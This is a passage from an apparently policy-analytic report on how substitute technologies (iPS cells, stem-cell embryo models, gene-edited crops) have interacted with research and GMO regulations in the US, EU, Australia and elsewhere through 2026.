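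Under the final guidelines, federal grants could support work on lines derived at any date, as long as the embryos came from fertility treatment and the donors had given proper consent. The Dickey–Wicker amendment stayed in force, so scientists still could not use federal money to derive a line. The consent rules also removed some lines from use. In December 2009, the government limited the Harvard lines to research on type 1 diabetes because the donors had agreed to that purpose. The junior scientist who had been waiting to use federal money for work on HUES9 lost her chance and considered leaving the field.

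The publication counts help to explain why a good substitute had not weakened the demand for change. Scott's team checked how many of the papers on human iPS cells also reported results from embryonic cells:

| Year | Papers on iPS cells | Those that also used embryonic cells | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 15 | 3 | 20% |
| 2010 | 158 | 98 | 62% |

Scientists needed to know whether iPS cells behaved like embryonic stem cells, so they grew both and compared them. One team found 55 senior scientists who had published papers using both types in 2008 and 2009, and only 14 who had used iPS cells alone. Most early adopters of iPS cells were established embryonic stem cell researchers, some of whom took up the new cells in case they lost their federal funding.

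iPS cells were therefore a complement to embryonic cells as well as a substitute for them. This changes the calculation of compliance cost. If a laboratory needs embryonic cells to make sense of its iPS cells, a ban on the first also reduces the value of the second. Scott concluded that an end to federal funding for embryonic stem cell research would do serious harm to iPS cell research too.

The counts cover only the first few years, when doubts about iPS cells were greatest, and a paper's use of both types doesn't prove that the research required both. Scott and Owen-Smith were also campaigning for more federal funding. Still, embryonic cells clearly dominated the field at that point. Owen-Smith and colleagues counted 574 papers on human pluripotent stem cells of all types in 2010. If both counts used the same definitions, iPS cells appeared in little more than a quarter of those papers.

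Opponents of the 2009 policy challenged it in court. Two of the plaintiffs were scientists who worked on adult stem cells, which the body uses to repair its tissues and which can form only a limited range of cell types. These scientists argued that embryonic research was drawing federal money away from work like theirs. In effect, suppliers of one substitute were defending a restriction, much as fossil-fuel companies appear to have done with nuclear power. In August 2010, a federal judge, Royce Lamberth, blocked all federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research. An appeals court suspended his order while it considered the case, then overturned it by two votes to one in April 2011. Lamberth ruled for the government that July.

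After that, the dispute gradually became less intense. When the first Trump administration restricted research on fetal tissue in 2019, it did not change the 2009 guidelines on embryonic stem cells. Federal support for embryonic cells has been roughly flat since 2019, while support for iPS cells has kept growing. iPS cells probably helped calm the dispute, but so did the guidelines, which gave most scientists access to the lines they wanted.

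### The pause of January 2026

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, keeps a registry of the embryonic stem cell lines that its grants may support. On 23 January 2026, it stopped reviewing applications to add new lines and asked the public whether other technologies could replace the cells. NIH (2026) explained that applications had declined and that iPS cells and adult stem cells could now complement embryonic cells or, in some cases, replace them. Scientists may still use the 503 approved lines, more than 200 of which carry mutations linked to disease.

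The pause itself had very little effect, because NIH had not approved a new line since December 2023. The request for comments could have much larger effects. NIH asked which studies would be impossible without embryonic stem cells and where further investment could produce a replacement. In the NIH press release, the deputy health secretary said that Americans "deserve better alternatives".

The International Society for Stem Cell Research (ISSCR), which represents nearly 5,000 scientists and others in the field, asked NIH to lift the pause. The ISSCR argues that embryonic cells remain the "gold standard" for pluripotency and that scientists still need them to validate iPS cells. It also warns that new restrictions could disrupt clinical trials just as treatments are nearing approval.

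In its *Public Comment* (2026), the Charlotte Lozier Institute, an anti-abortion research organisation, urged NIH to stop funding embryonic stem cell research altogether. It cited the growing use of iPS cells as evidence that embryonic stem cells can be replaced. It also quoted the biologist Stephen Jay Gould, who supported embryonic stem cell research in 2001 but wrote that he would gladly obtain similar cells in another way, even if it took considerably more time and money. The institute argued that this other way now exists.

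But the institute's case does not depend entirely on the substitute. It expected scientists to name experiments that require embryonic cells and replied in advance that scientific usefulness alone does not justify public funding. It also predicted that many Americans would refuse treatments derived from embryos, as some had refused Covid-19 vaccines because of their links to cells from abortions. A good substitute means that less is lost by restricting the research, but people who hold this view would support the restriction anyway.

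FASEB, a coalition of 20 American scientific societies, takes a position between these in its *Response to Request for Information* (2026). It accepts that federal limits helped prompt the shift to iPS cells, and that existing embryonic lines are enough to test whether new iPS cells are pluripotent. But it says the two types are not fully interchangeable and wants NIH to resume registering new lines, with clear criteria for when a new one is necessary. It also wants more funding for the alternatives, including embryo models made from iPS cells. Under such criteria, the few scientists without an adequate substitute could still get the cells they needed.

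The ISSCR argues that new limits "would not prevent a single human embryo from being destroyed" (quoted in Progress Educational Trust, *Stem cell society objects to human embryonic stem cell registry pause*, 2026). This is persuasive for the 503 existing lines, since the embryos they came from no longer exist. It is less convincing for future lines, because although federal money cannot pay to derive them, a line is worth more to the clinic or company that makes it if federally funded scientists can use it. Bush's cut-off date was designed to remove that incentive. With so few new applications, though, the number of embryos affected is probably small.

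Both sides also cite the progress of treatments. The ISSCR lists phase III trials, usually the last stage before a company seeks approval, of embryonic-cell treatments for Parkinson's disease, type 1 diabetes and drug-resistant epilepsy, although Progress Educational Trust reports that the epilepsy trial had not yet begun. Nearly half of the world's trials of products from embryonic cells were in the United States in late 2024. The Charlotte Lozier Institute replies that only adult stem cells have so far produced treatments approved by the American drug regulator. It cites a 2025 review by Agnete Kirkeby and colleagues, which found that trials of iPS cells had been expanding since 2019 while those of embryonic cells had been tapering off.

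The two accounts are compatible. Scientists had human embryonic stem cells nine years before human iPS cells, which probably helps explain why some treatments made from embryonic cells have reached late trials even though developers of newer treatments increasingly choose iPS cells. If so, a ban on embryonic cells should hinder new projects less over time. It would still seriously hinder a company close to approval, because switching to iPS cells at that stage would mean repeating years of tests.

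NIH stopped accepting comments on 24 April 2026. Its web page for the request, last updated in June, shows no decision, and no later announcement had been found by early October.

### Fetal tissue

NIH went further with fetal tissue. On 22 January 2026, the day before the registry pause, it ended funding for research that uses tissue from elective abortions. Scientists use such tissue to study early human development and to give laboratory mice parts of a human immune system, which makes the mice useful for HIV research. NIH (2026) justified the decision by citing falling use of the tissue and better alternatives, including *organoids* (small organ-like structures grown from cells), computer models and chips that carry living tissue. In *Research Using Human Fetal Tissue* (2026), the health department (HHS) extended the policy to its other agencies.

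The justification has changed since the first Trump administration. According to Fierce Biotech's *NIH imposes full ban of aborted fetal tissue in research*, officials said the 2019 restrictions were meant to promote the dignity of human life. Those rules stopped fetal tissue research in NIH's own laboratories and subjected outside applicants to stricter review. The 2026 rule is broader, but NIH now presents it mainly as a matter of scientific progress, though the health department's statement also mentions dignity. Officials who want a restriction for moral reasons can evidently use the existence of a substitute to defend it to people who do not share those reasons.

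HealthDay's *NIH Ends Funding for Research Using Human Fetal Tissue* (2026) reports that NIH spending on this research fell from $115 million in 2018 to $53 million, across 77 projects, in the 2024 fiscal year. Jerome Zack, a microbiologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, attributed the drop in projects to earlier restrictions in Scientific American's *NIH ends fetal tissue research*. In 2020, a review board filled with opponents of abortion had rejected almost every proposal it considered. The Biden administration lifted the restrictions in 2021.

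If Zack is right, officials used the effect of one restriction as evidence for the next. Spending in 2024 was still less than half its 2018 level, three years after the restrictions ended. Better alternatives could account for that, but so could scientists' reluctance to start long projects that another election might stop, and the spending figures alone are not enough to tell which. The evidence on embryonic stem cells is a little easier to interpret, because federal rules on them had been fairly stable since 2011 by the time applications for new lines largely stopped. Even there, scientists may have stopped applying because 503 lines were enough, in which case the drop in applications would be weak evidence about whether iPS cells could replace embryonic stem cells.

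Scientists also dispute the quality of the substitutes. The ISSCR's policy director, Tyler Lamb, told Fierce Biotech that organoids and similar tools often complement fetal tissue rather than replace it. Researchers need fetal tissue to check whether an organoid resembles it, just as they needed embryonic stem cells to check iPS cells.

Because of its exemptions, the decision hurt few people. AP's *Trump administration halts use of human fetal tissue in NIH-funded research* reports that scientists may still use cell lines made from fetal cells years ago. The rule also allows tissue from miscarriages and stillbirths, although Scientific American notes that such tissue does not work well for research. Most of the loss therefore falls on a few dozen research groups. Scientists who keep their grants can spend the money on other experiments, but Zack says some of his work has no good alternatives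 and few other sources of funding.

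## Stem-cell-based embryo models and the fourteen-day limit

Making iPS cells doesn't destroy an embryo, but in the right conditions iPS cells and embryonic stem cells can both assemble into three-dimensional structures that resemble an early human embryo. Many countries forbid growing a human embryo in the laboratory for more than 14 days, but most wrote that limit before anyone could make these structures, and the limit often doesn't cover them.

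### The limit and its legal force

An American government advisory board proposed the limit in 1979. It falls just before the *primitive streak*, a band of cells, appears on about day 15. The streak marks the start of *gastrulation*, when the embryo forms the three layers of cells that later produce all the organs. An embryo can split into identical twins until about this stage, so some ethicists think an individual begins to exist at this point.

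At least a dozen countries, including the United Kingdom, Canada and South Korea, have written the fourteen-day limit into law, according to Scientific American's *Limit on Lab-Grown Human Embryos Dropped by Stem Cell Body*. In the United States, it is only a standard that guides scientists and the committees that review their work. In *What counts as an embryo?*, Sawai, Ishida and colleagues (2026) compared six Asian jurisdictions and found the limit in statutes in Singapore and South Korea, but only in guidelines in China, Japan, Malaysia and Taiwan.

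For nearly four decades, the fourteen-day limit did not hold back research because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a dish for that long. In 2016, two teams grew embryos for up to 13 days and then ended the experiments to comply. After that, the limit stopped scientists from watching gastrulation just as this was becoming possible. In May 2021, the ISSCR, the stem cell scientists' society, dropped the fixed limit from its guidelines and recommended that committees judge longer experiments case by case, though national laws still applied.

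### What scientists can grow

A *blastoid* imitates the blastocyst, the hollow ball of cells that an embryo becomes after five to seven days. It contains versions of the blastocyst's three cell types: the epiblast, which forms the body; the trophoblast, which forms much of the placenta; and the hypoblast, which helps to form the yolk sac. Scientists reported the first human blastoids in 2021. *Gastruloids* imitate a slightly later embryo but usually lack the trophoblast, the hypoblast or both. Other models skip the blastocyst stage and start around the time an embryo would implant in the womb.

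Clark, Cook-Andersen and colleagues (2025) stress in *Stem cell-based embryo models*, an ISSCR working group report, that none of these models is biologically equivalent to an embryo. But similar models made from mouse cells have formed the beginnings of a heart, and some human blastoids appear to have kept developing in an organised way for up to 21 days. A newly formed blastoid already resembles an embryo nearly a week old, so in elapsed time these had gone well past 14 days. They developed more slowly than embryos, though, and reached only early gastrulation.

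### Outside the definition

Embryo models can be a way around the fourteen-day limit because the limit applies only to what the law defines as an embryo. In *Modelling policy development*, Fabbri, Ginoza and colleagues identify three criteria that national definitions use: how the entity came into being, what stage it has reached, and what it could become. If a law counts only products of fertilisation as embryos, the limit does not cover a structure grown from stem cells, however closely it resembles an embryo.

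The table draws on Sawai and colleagues for the Asian laws. The British and Dutch definitions come from Holm (2025), in *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research*. The Australian decisions come from the National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), whose licensing committee regulates embryo research.

| Jurisdiction | What the law counts as an embryo | Position of embryo models |
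|---|---|---|
| South Korea | A fertilised egg and the cells that develop from it | Outside the definition |
| Taiwan | A fertilised egg that has been dividing for less than eight weeks | Outside the definition |
| United Kingdom | "A live human embryo" | Unclear |
| Singapore | A live embryo started by fertilisation or other means | Unclear, and untested in court |
| Japan | Cells able to develop into an individual in the womb | Outside for now, under separate guidelines |
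| Netherlands | Cells with the capacity to develop into a human being | Some plausibly covered |
| Australia | The product of fertilisation, or of another process that could take it to the primitive streak | Blastoids covered, one type of gastruloid not |

Japan and Australia both classify an entity by what it could become, but they reach different answers about current models because Australia requires only the potential to reach the primitive streak stage. A blastoid may have that potential even if it could never develop into a baby.

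The reasons for protecting embryos depend much less on fertilisation. The Warnock Report of 1984, which shaped British law, concluded that the human embryo "ought to have a special status". Most arguments for that status concern what the embryo is or could become, and they would apply equally to a structure that started as a skin cell but had the same potential.

Adding models to the legal definition of an embryo would not be enough to apply the fourteen-day limit to them, because the limit also needs a starting date. Models have no fertilisation date to count from. They may also begin at a stage that an embryo takes a week or more to reach, develop faster or slower, or skip stages. PET and Cambridge Reproduction's *Code of Practice for the Generation and Use of Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models* (2024), a voluntary British code, gives these as reasons for not setting a single time limit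 for all models.

Scientists who used embryo models were not necessarily trying to evade the law. Scientific American reported in 2021 that some applied the 14-day limit to their models, although nothing required it, because they were unsure what their colleagues considered acceptable.

### The case for the models

Many pregnancies fail during implantation or in the weeks after it, when the embryo is out of sight in the womb. Scientists know these stages mainly from donated embryos grown for less than two weeks and from rare tissue recovered after terminations. Models could show why some pregnancies fail and which drugs harm embryos, and could help improve fertility treatment. Scientists can also grow many genetically almost identical models from a single cell line, then alter one gene to see what changes. They could not do this with donated embryos, which are scarce and genetically different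 from one another.

There are moral as well as practical reasons to use models in place of embryos. The Warnock Report held that researchers should not use human embryos if they could achieve the same purpose in another way. The British code points out that unnecessary restrictions on models could work against that principle.

NHMRC (2026) reports that by the end of February, Monash University in Australia had made 37,017 blastoids under a licence that allows 117,010. Researchers working under the country's other three active licences had used 11 embryos in total. Monash could never have obtained 37,000 donated embryos, so most of its research would not have happened without blastoids, and the number of embryos spared is much smaller. On the Australian view that a blastoid is an embryo, the models have greatly increased the number of embryos used in research.

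The models also cannot yet replace real embryos. Clark and colleagues expect them to reduce the number of embryos that scientists use, but say that scientists will still need embryos to check the models and to test any discovery before a fertility clinic adopts it. In 2021, Robin Lovell-Badge, who chaired the ISSCR committee that wrote the guidelines, gave the need to check models as a reason for relaxing the limit, because scientists cannot fully compare a model of a later stage with a real embryo if they have to stop growing the embryo at 14 days. Embryo models therefore give scientists a new reason to use real embryos, as iPS cells did for embryonic stem cells.

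### The ISSCR's two attempts

The ISSCR first set detailed rules for models in 2021, when very few human models existed. It divided them into "integrated" models, which contained the epiblast and all the supporting tissues outside the body of the embryo, and "non-integrated" models, which lacked at least one of these. Scientists needed a specialist committee's approval to work with an integrated model but normally only had to report work on a non-integrated one. The reasoning was that a structure without trophoblast could not implant or form a placenta, so it could not develop very far.

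Within four years, newer models had undermined that reasoning. Scientists found that some models without trophoblast could still organise themselves in complex ways, and that chemical signals added to the dish could stand in for the missing tissues. The rule had therefore created a workaround by letting laboratories grow an advanced model under the lighter rules simply because the model lacked one type of cell.

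In June 2025, Clark and colleagues proposed dropping the distinction. They recommended that a specialist committee review every three-dimensional model designed to resemble an embryo, in as much detail as its complexity warrants. Scientists would have to explain why a simpler model would not suffice and set a time limit linked to the stage they wanted to study. The proposal would exempt two-dimensional cultures and structures that imitate only the placenta or yolk sac.

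The ISSCR adopted these changes in August (ISSCR, 2025). It kept its ban on transferring a human embryo model to a womb and added a ban on growing models outside the body to the point of potential viability. The working group had explained at a webinar that viability meant survival outside the artificial system. But PET, a British charity that publishes news on fertility and genetics, noted that medical advances are making premature babies viable earlier and that the term may need a more detailed definition.

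The ISSCR now treats embryos and models more alike than it did before 2021. It sets no fixed number of days for either and relies on committees instead. Its guidelines are not law, but research institutions, funders and journals often follow them, particularly in the United States. McKay (2026) reports in *The Embryo Nobody Conceived, and the Law That Never Saw It Coming* that no law there settles when a model becomes an embryo.

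Lewis and Holm (2026), in *Human stem cell-based embryo models and the 2025 ISSCR Guidelines*, think the new rules still leave gaps. Committees usually review one project at a time, so a laboratory could develop a placenta-like structure in one exempt project and an artificial womb lining in another, and the specialist committee might not learn until late that the laboratory planned to combine them with an embryo model. The guidelines also exempt three-dimensional structures that imitate only a specific stage or part of the body, which leaves room for disagreement over partial models such as gastruloids. Lewis and Holm propose that scientists consult the committee as soon as they plan a step that would make a model more complete.

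### Australia, Britain and the laws of 2026

Australia could apply its existing law because its parliament had defined "embryo" broadly in 2002. NHMRC's *Regulation of research involving human embryos and embryo-like structures in Australia* (2023) reports that the Monash team contacted the regulator in June 2020, after finding that reprogrammed skin cells had formed blastocyst-like structures, or blastoids. The team had grown them for no more than 11 days and agreed to make no more while it waited for a decision. In October 2020, the regulator ruled that they were embryos, and it issued a licence two years later. The team lost more than two years in a fast-moving field, but it can now make blastoids on a large scale.

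The Australian regulator applies the 14-day limit by stage of development, which solves the problem that embryo models have no starting date to count from. Scientists must stop when a model looks like a 14-day embryo or its genes behave like those of one. The regulator's treatment of gastruloids is harder to defend. In 2023, it decided that one type was not an embryo because it lacked some of the supporting tissues. The ISSCR abandoned much the same test two years later. Those tissues still matter if the legal question is whether a structure could ever become a whole embryo, but they are a poor guide to how far it can develop.

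The British code covers all human embryo models and leaves an oversight committee to set a time limit for each project. The code would treat a model as an embryo under British law if scientists judged it very likely capable of developing fully in a womb. But in August 2025, PET reported that the committee and a planned public register were still waiting for funding. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent advisory body, wants parliament to amend the law, partly because the current uncertainty could lead to legal action that halts the research.

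Other governments have begun to write rules for models. China issued guidelines in 2025 that ban implanting them and require criteria for ending each experiment. Japan's revised guidelines came into force in April 2026. Scientists there must now obtain ethical review and notify the government even when they make models from widely available iPS cells, work that previously had no formal oversight. Japan does not limit how long models may be grown. A Dutch government bill would apply the 14-day limit to models above a certain threshold, according to PET's *The Dutch Embryo Act at a crossroads*. The bill would still let scientists create such models for research, although Dutch law forbids creating ordinary embryos for that purpose.

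### The problem of a faithful model

Clark and colleagues write that a model's validity depends on how closely it resembles an embryo. But that resemblance is also the main reason to regulate it like one. Chemists could look for a refrigerant that was both useful and less harmful because the ability to cool a room is separate from the tendency to damage the ozone layer. With embryo models, a closer resemblance can make the substitute more useful and also bring back more of what the restriction was meant to prevent.

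The amount of harm leakage from embryo models depends on why one objects to growing embryos past 14 days. If the reason is their potential to become a person, leakage rises as models acquire that potential. If the reason is suffering, there is none at present, since the British code cites medical evidence that a fetus is unlikely to feel pain before 28 weeks. But that argument would also allow scientists to grow real embryos well beyond 14 days. Only someone who thinks fertilisation itself matters can consistently keep the limit for embryos and exempt a perfect copy.

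Scientists can partly avoid the problem by making models that reproduce only the parts of the embryo they need to study. A team studying the amniotic sac does not need a model that could form a brain. This is why both the ISSCR and the British code ask scientists to justify using a complex model when a simpler one might do. The failure of the 2021 rules shows that leaving out a tissue does not reliably stop development, but doing so may still be the best option for many experiments.

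Today's models are some way from perfect copies of embryos. Jackson (2024), in *Regulating embryo models in the UK*, wrote that scientists increasingly appeared able to make entities effectively indistinguishable from embryos, but a more recent University of Sydney study suggests otherwise. The study, described in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Discovered a Major Problem With Lab-Grown Human Embryo Models*, used gene activity in more than 14,000 cells from human embryos to assess blastoids made by four leading methods. Some blastoids reproduced all three main cell types fairly well, but others contained many cells that matched no known embryo cell, and none fully matched a natural embryo.

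Regulators will probably have to rely on comparisons of this kind, because the ISSCR and the British code both forbid the direct test of a model's potential, which would be to place it in a womb. Lewis and Holm warn against relying on animal experiments instead, because implantation and early development differ too much between species. The Sydney team has published its data and methods so that other scientists can find and correct the faults in their models.

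## Gene-edited crops and the legal definition of a GMO

Most governments that restricted genetically modified organisms (GMOs) defined them when breeders had only one practical way to put a chosen gene into a crop. Breeders can now alter a plant's DNA in ways that those definitions may not cover. American regulators chose not to restrict most of these plants. The European Union's highest court ruled that the EU's restrictions did apply to them, and in 2026 the EU's legislators changed the law.

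### Three ways to change a plant's DNA

Mutation breeding is older than genetic engineering and gene editing. Since the late 1920s, breeders have exposed seeds to radiation or chemicals that damage DNA at random, then kept the few plants with a useful new trait. More than 3,000 crop varieties came from this method, including some red grapefruit and brewing barley. These varieties also carry many other mutations that breeders did not select.

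A *transgenic* crop contains DNA from another species. Insect-resistant maize, for example, has a soil bacterium's gene for a protein that kills caterpillars. Breeders often add such genes using *Agrobacterium*, a microbe that naturally inserts some of its own DNA into plants and causes tumours. They replace the tumour genes with the gene they want.

*Gene editing* changes DNA at a chosen site. In CRISPR, the best-known method, a guide molecule leads an enzyme to a matching stretch of DNA, and the enzyme cuts it. When the cell repairs the cut, it often loses or gains a few *nucleotides*, the letters of the DNA code, which can disable a gene. Breeders sometimes add the genes for the cutting enzyme to the plant and later remove them by ordinary crossing, so the finished plant need not contain foreign DNA.

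A *process-based* rule applies to a plant because of the technique used to make it. A *product-based* rule applies because of the finished plant's traits, so it treats a herbicide-tolerant plant the same way whether the breeder used radiation or CRISPR. Canada comes closest to the product-based approach, the EU has mostly followed the process-based one, and the American rules combine the two.

### "Am I Regulated?"

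Congress never passed a law specifically on genetically modified crops. Under a 1986 policy, existing agencies divided regulation among themselves, and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) relied on its powers over plant pests, the organisms that damage plants. *USDA APHIS Compliance and Inspection Updates* (Grant, 2026) sets out the resulting test. A "regulated article" must be a product of genetic engineering that either contains material from a plant pest or an unknown organism, or that officials have reason to believe is a plant pest.

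Most transgenic crops came under the rules because their makers used *Agrobacterium*, a plant pest, to create them, regardless of the new trait. In 2011, the garden company Scotts Miracle-Gro avoided the rules by using a gene gun to insert genes from other plants into Kentucky bluegrass. The grass was transgenic and could survive the weedkiller glyphosate, but it contained no pest DNA, and the USDA concluded that it was not a regulated article.

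Developers had good reason to avoid the rules. To sell a regulated plant freely, they had to petition the USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) and supply enough data for a full risk assessment. BIO (2023), the biotechnology industry's trade association, cites an estimate that regulation accounts for $43.2 million of the cost of bringing a transgenic trait to market and 8.4 of the 16.5 years it takes. BIO lobbies for lighter rules, so it has a reason to cite a high figure, but even half that sum would be more than most university laboratories could afford.

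As more developers found ways to leave out pest DNA, APHIS created a voluntary procedure called "Am I Regulated?". A developer describes a plant in a letter, and APHIS replies with a statement of whether the plant is a regulated article. The reply is not a finding that the plant is safe.

The best-known letter came from Yinong Yang, a plant scientist at Pennsylvania State University, who wrote to APHIS in October 2015. White button mushrooms turn brown when an enzyme called polyphenol oxidase reacts with other chemicals in damaged tissue. Yang used CRISPR to delete a few nucleotides from one of the mushroom's six genes for this enzyme, which cut the enzyme's activity by about 30 per cent. In April 2016, APHIS replied that its rules did not apply because the mushroom contained no DNA from a plant pest and was not itself a pest. It added that other agencies, such as the Food and Drug Administration,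 might still have authority over the mushroom.

Like the mushroom, an apple developed by the Canadian company Okanagan Specialty Fruits resisted browning because it produced much less of the same enzyme. But the Agriculture Department treated the apple very differently because Okanagan had used *Agrobacterium* and a piece of DNA from a plant virus. The company had to file a petition, and the decision took more than four years.

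### Who sent the letters

*Lessons for a SECURE Future* (George, Hornstein and colleagues, 2022) compared all 170 letters that developers sent up to 2020 with 131 petitions filed over three decades. Companies with at least 250 employees filed 107 of the petitions but sent only 29 of the letters. Smaller companies sent 86 letters and universities sent 46. The letters also covered a wider range of crops and traits than the petitions.

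According to Grant's yearly figures, APHIS received 86 letters between 2010 and 2019 and another 86 in 2020. It closed the procedure in June 2020 because a new rule was replacing it, so many developers were probably hurrying to get an answer under the old rule. In 2019, APHIS took an average of 120 days to answer a letter and 447 days to decide a petition.

Counting letters does not show how many products reached farmers. A letter can cover several plants, including hypothetical ones, and a university may ask only so that it can run field trials. The procedure was also optional, so developers who were sure of their legal position could sell a plant without writing. The figures do suggest that small developers entered the field where the rules were light, but cheap editing tools arrived in the same decade and would have attracted some of them anyway.

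### The 2020 rule and its annulment

The USDA tried to replace its pest-DNA test several times. According to the Federal Register (2020), one proposal drew 203 comments, many calling it too burdensome, and the USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) withdrew it. In May 2020, APHIS issued the SECURE rule, which exempted plants with certain changes that conventional breeding could also achieve. A plant qualified if it had a single deletion, a change of one nucleotide, or a gene already present in the species' gene pool. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, developers could decide for themselves whether a plant was exempt, although many still asked APHIS to confirm it.

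SECURE was stricter than the letters in some respects, although it is often described as deregulation. George and colleagues point out that it required a review for plants with several edits and for new kinds of transgenic plant, even those with no pest DNA. Another bluegrass like the one Scotts made would therefore have needed a review. SECURE was more lenient towards transgenic plants that repeated a combination of crop, trait and mechanism that APHIS had already cleared. In late 2024, APHIS also exempted plants with up to 12 edits, provided each edit qualified on its own and was in a different gene.

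On 2 December 2024, a federal court in California struck down the rule. JD Supra, a legal news site, reports that the judge found APHIS had failed to analyse conflicting scientific evidence on the exemption for changes that breeding could achieve. The judge did not apply the decision retroactively, because at least 99 plants had already received exemptions. APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations* confirms that those decisions remain valid and that the letters procedure resumed on 8 January 2025.

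The ruling was a victory for critics of SECURE, but it left most edited plants unregulated. Under the restored test, a plant with no pest DNA is exempt whether it has one edit or 30. By mid-September 2025, developers had sent APHIS 65 new letters, 50 of them about edited products, and the agency was answering them in 27 days on average.

The old test may not last either. In May 2026, the USDA asked for comments on a replacement, with a deadline of 15 June. Bergeson and Hutton (2026), in *USDA RFI Seeks Input on Regulatory Considerations*, report that APHIS said it had not found a distinct set of risks from genetically engineered plants. It also asked whether its plant-pest rules should continue to distinguish these plants from conventional ones at all.

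### The European exemption

Directive 2001/18, the EU's main law on releasing GMOs, defines a GMO as an organism whose genetic material has changed in a way that does not happen through natural mating or recombination. This definition covers plants bred with radiation or chemicals. The legislators did not want to regulate thousands of familiar varieties, so they exempted organisms made by deliberately causing mutations (*mutagenesis*). According to the directive's preamble, its exemptions are for techniques with a long safety record.

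Gene editing also causes mutations deliberately, so breeders could argue that the exemption covered it. Confédération paysanne, a French farmers' union, and several other groups challenged this interpretation in the French courts, which referred the matter to the EU's Court of Justice. On 25 July 2018, in case C-528/16, the court ruled that the exemption did not cover techniques that had appeared or mostly developed since 2001. It reasoned that their risks might prove similar to those of transgenic methods.

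As a result, a breeder did not need authorisation under the GMO rules to sell a plant with thousands of unknown mutations from radiation, but needed a full assessment to sell one with a single known edit. The ruling was also hard to enforce. The EU's network of GMO laboratories reported in 2023 that no test can tell an edited plant from a conventional one if their DNA sequences are identical, so an inspector who found the edited sequence in imported grain could not prove that anyone had edited it.

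In 2019, EU governments asked the European Commission, the EU's executive, to study the problem. The Commission concluded in a 2021 report that the GMO laws did not suit these plants, and in July 2023 it proposed a new regulation with two categories. Category 1 plants would be exempt from the GMO rules. To qualify, a plant could have no more than 20 genetic changes of specified kinds, with each insertion or substitution up to 20 nucleotides long.

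Parliament and national governments reached a deal in December 2025. Food Ingredients First's *NGT update* reports that Parliament approved the final text on 17 June 2026 by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions. The European Commission says the regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will not apply until 17 July 2028. Until then, edited plants remain subject to the existing GMO rules.

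### What the new regulation exempts

The final text, the European Parliament and Council's *Plants Obtained by Certain New Genomic Techniques and Their Products* (2026), sets these conditions for category 1:

1. The finished plant contains no DNA from outside the breeders' gene pool, which includes every species that breeders can cross with the crop, even by difficult laboratory methods.
2. Each insertion or substitution is at most 20 nucleotides long, unless the new DNA is a continuous sequence from that gene pool. Deletions can be any size.
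3. Targeted mutations do not exceed three in any one protein-coding sequence.
4. The total does not exceed 20 for each copy of the plant's basic set of chromosomes.
5. The breeder did not intend the changes to make the plant tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide.

The fourth condition is looser than the one in the 2023 proposal because it allows more changes in plants with more copies of their chromosomes, and many crops have several. Bread wheat has six copies and barley has two, so wheat may have three times as many changes. Offspring from ordinary crosses between category 1 plants keep category 1 status without a new check, even if they inherit edits from both parents.

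Before a field trial or a sale, the breeder must ask the authorities to confirm that the plant qualifies. The authorities have 30 working days to check the evidence, with more time for objections and the formal decision. They do not assess risk. Plants that do not qualify go into category 2 and need authorisation under the GMO laws, with some adjustments. Transgenic plants remain under the GMO laws without those adjustments.

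The European Commission has not yet settled the rules on what evidence breeders must provide. Its *Implementation Strategy for Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* schedules their adoption for early 2028.

The table compares how the American and European rules treat five kinds of plant:

| Plant | US, SECURE rule (2020–2024) | US, since December 2024 | EU, until July 2028 | EU, from July 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
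| Bred with radiation | Outside the rules | Outside the rules | Exempt | Exempt |
| One small edit | Exempt | Outside the rules | GMO rules | Exempt after a check |
| Herbicide tolerance from one small edit | Exempt | Outside the rules | GMO rules | Adjusted GMO rules |
| New transgenic plant with plant-pest DNA | Review | Permit or petition | GMO rules | GMO rules |
| New transgenic plant without plant-pest DNA | Review | Usually outside the rules | GMO rules | GMO rules |

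England, no longer bound by EU rules, acted sooner. The Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023 exempts organisms whose genetic changes could have come from traditional breeding or natural processes, and regulations made in 2025 brought the exemption into effect for plants. The Act sets no limit on the number of edits and does not exclude herbicide tolerance. The *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026) from Defra, the British environment and farming department, treats the new EU regulation as within the scope of the Windsor Framework, the agreement that keeps some EU law in force in Northern Ireland. Breeders may therefore face different rules in different parts of the United Kingdom.

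### What reached the market

Few edited foods have reached shops. The American company Calyxt began selling oil from an edited soybean in 2019, and Cibus has sold an edited oilseed rape that tolerates herbicides. In 2021, the Japanese firm Sanatech Seed launched a tomato with more of a compound that may lower blood pressure. The American start-up Pairwise introduced milder-tasting mustard greens in 2023 and later licensed them to Bayer. Yang's mushroom does not appear to have gone on sale.

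The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels* lists low-gluten wheat, disease-resistant potatoes and drought-tolerant maize among the products already available or in advanced development outside the EU. According to the National Law Review, APHIS cleared plants from small companies under SECURE's review procedure, including two higher-yielding soybeans from Inari and a cowpea from Better Seeds.

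Light regulation has therefore produced many entrants but few commercial successes. Regulation may not have been the main obstacle for these products. A company still needs farmers to grow the crop, processors to keep it separate if it is to earn a premium, and shoppers to pay that premium. Exporters also had to consider the European market, where an edited crop was illegal without authorisation, regardless of the USDA's decision.

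Gene editing cannot do everything transgenic methods can. Breeders cannot use a few small edits to give maize the bacterial gene that kills caterpillars, so the exemptions don't help farmers who want that trait. But the exemptions may have reduced pressure to relax the rules on transgenic crops, because universities and small firms that could use editing no longer had much reason to campaign for easier petitions.

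The European outcome fits this explanation. Legislators exempted many edited plants but left the rules on transgenic plants unchanged, saying there was "no indication" that those rules needed changing. The substitute may have entrenched the restriction, although European governments had resisted transgenic crops for decades before gene editing arrived. The American experience suggests the opposite. SECURE relaxed some rules on transgenic plants, and since its annulment APHIS has announced a faster petition procedure and questioned whether genetic engineering needs separate plant-pest rules.

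### Evasion or equivalence

Critics regard the exemptions as deregulation and the plants as workarounds. Inf'OGM, a French organisation that follows the issue, says that the EU regulation frees most of the expected "new GMOs" from the usual rules even though they still meet the legal definition of a GMO. Supporters reply that using CRISPR to make a plant that breeding could have produced does not make the plant more dangerous. If they are right, the exemptions remove a regulatory burden and allow almost none of the harm the rules were meant to prevent.

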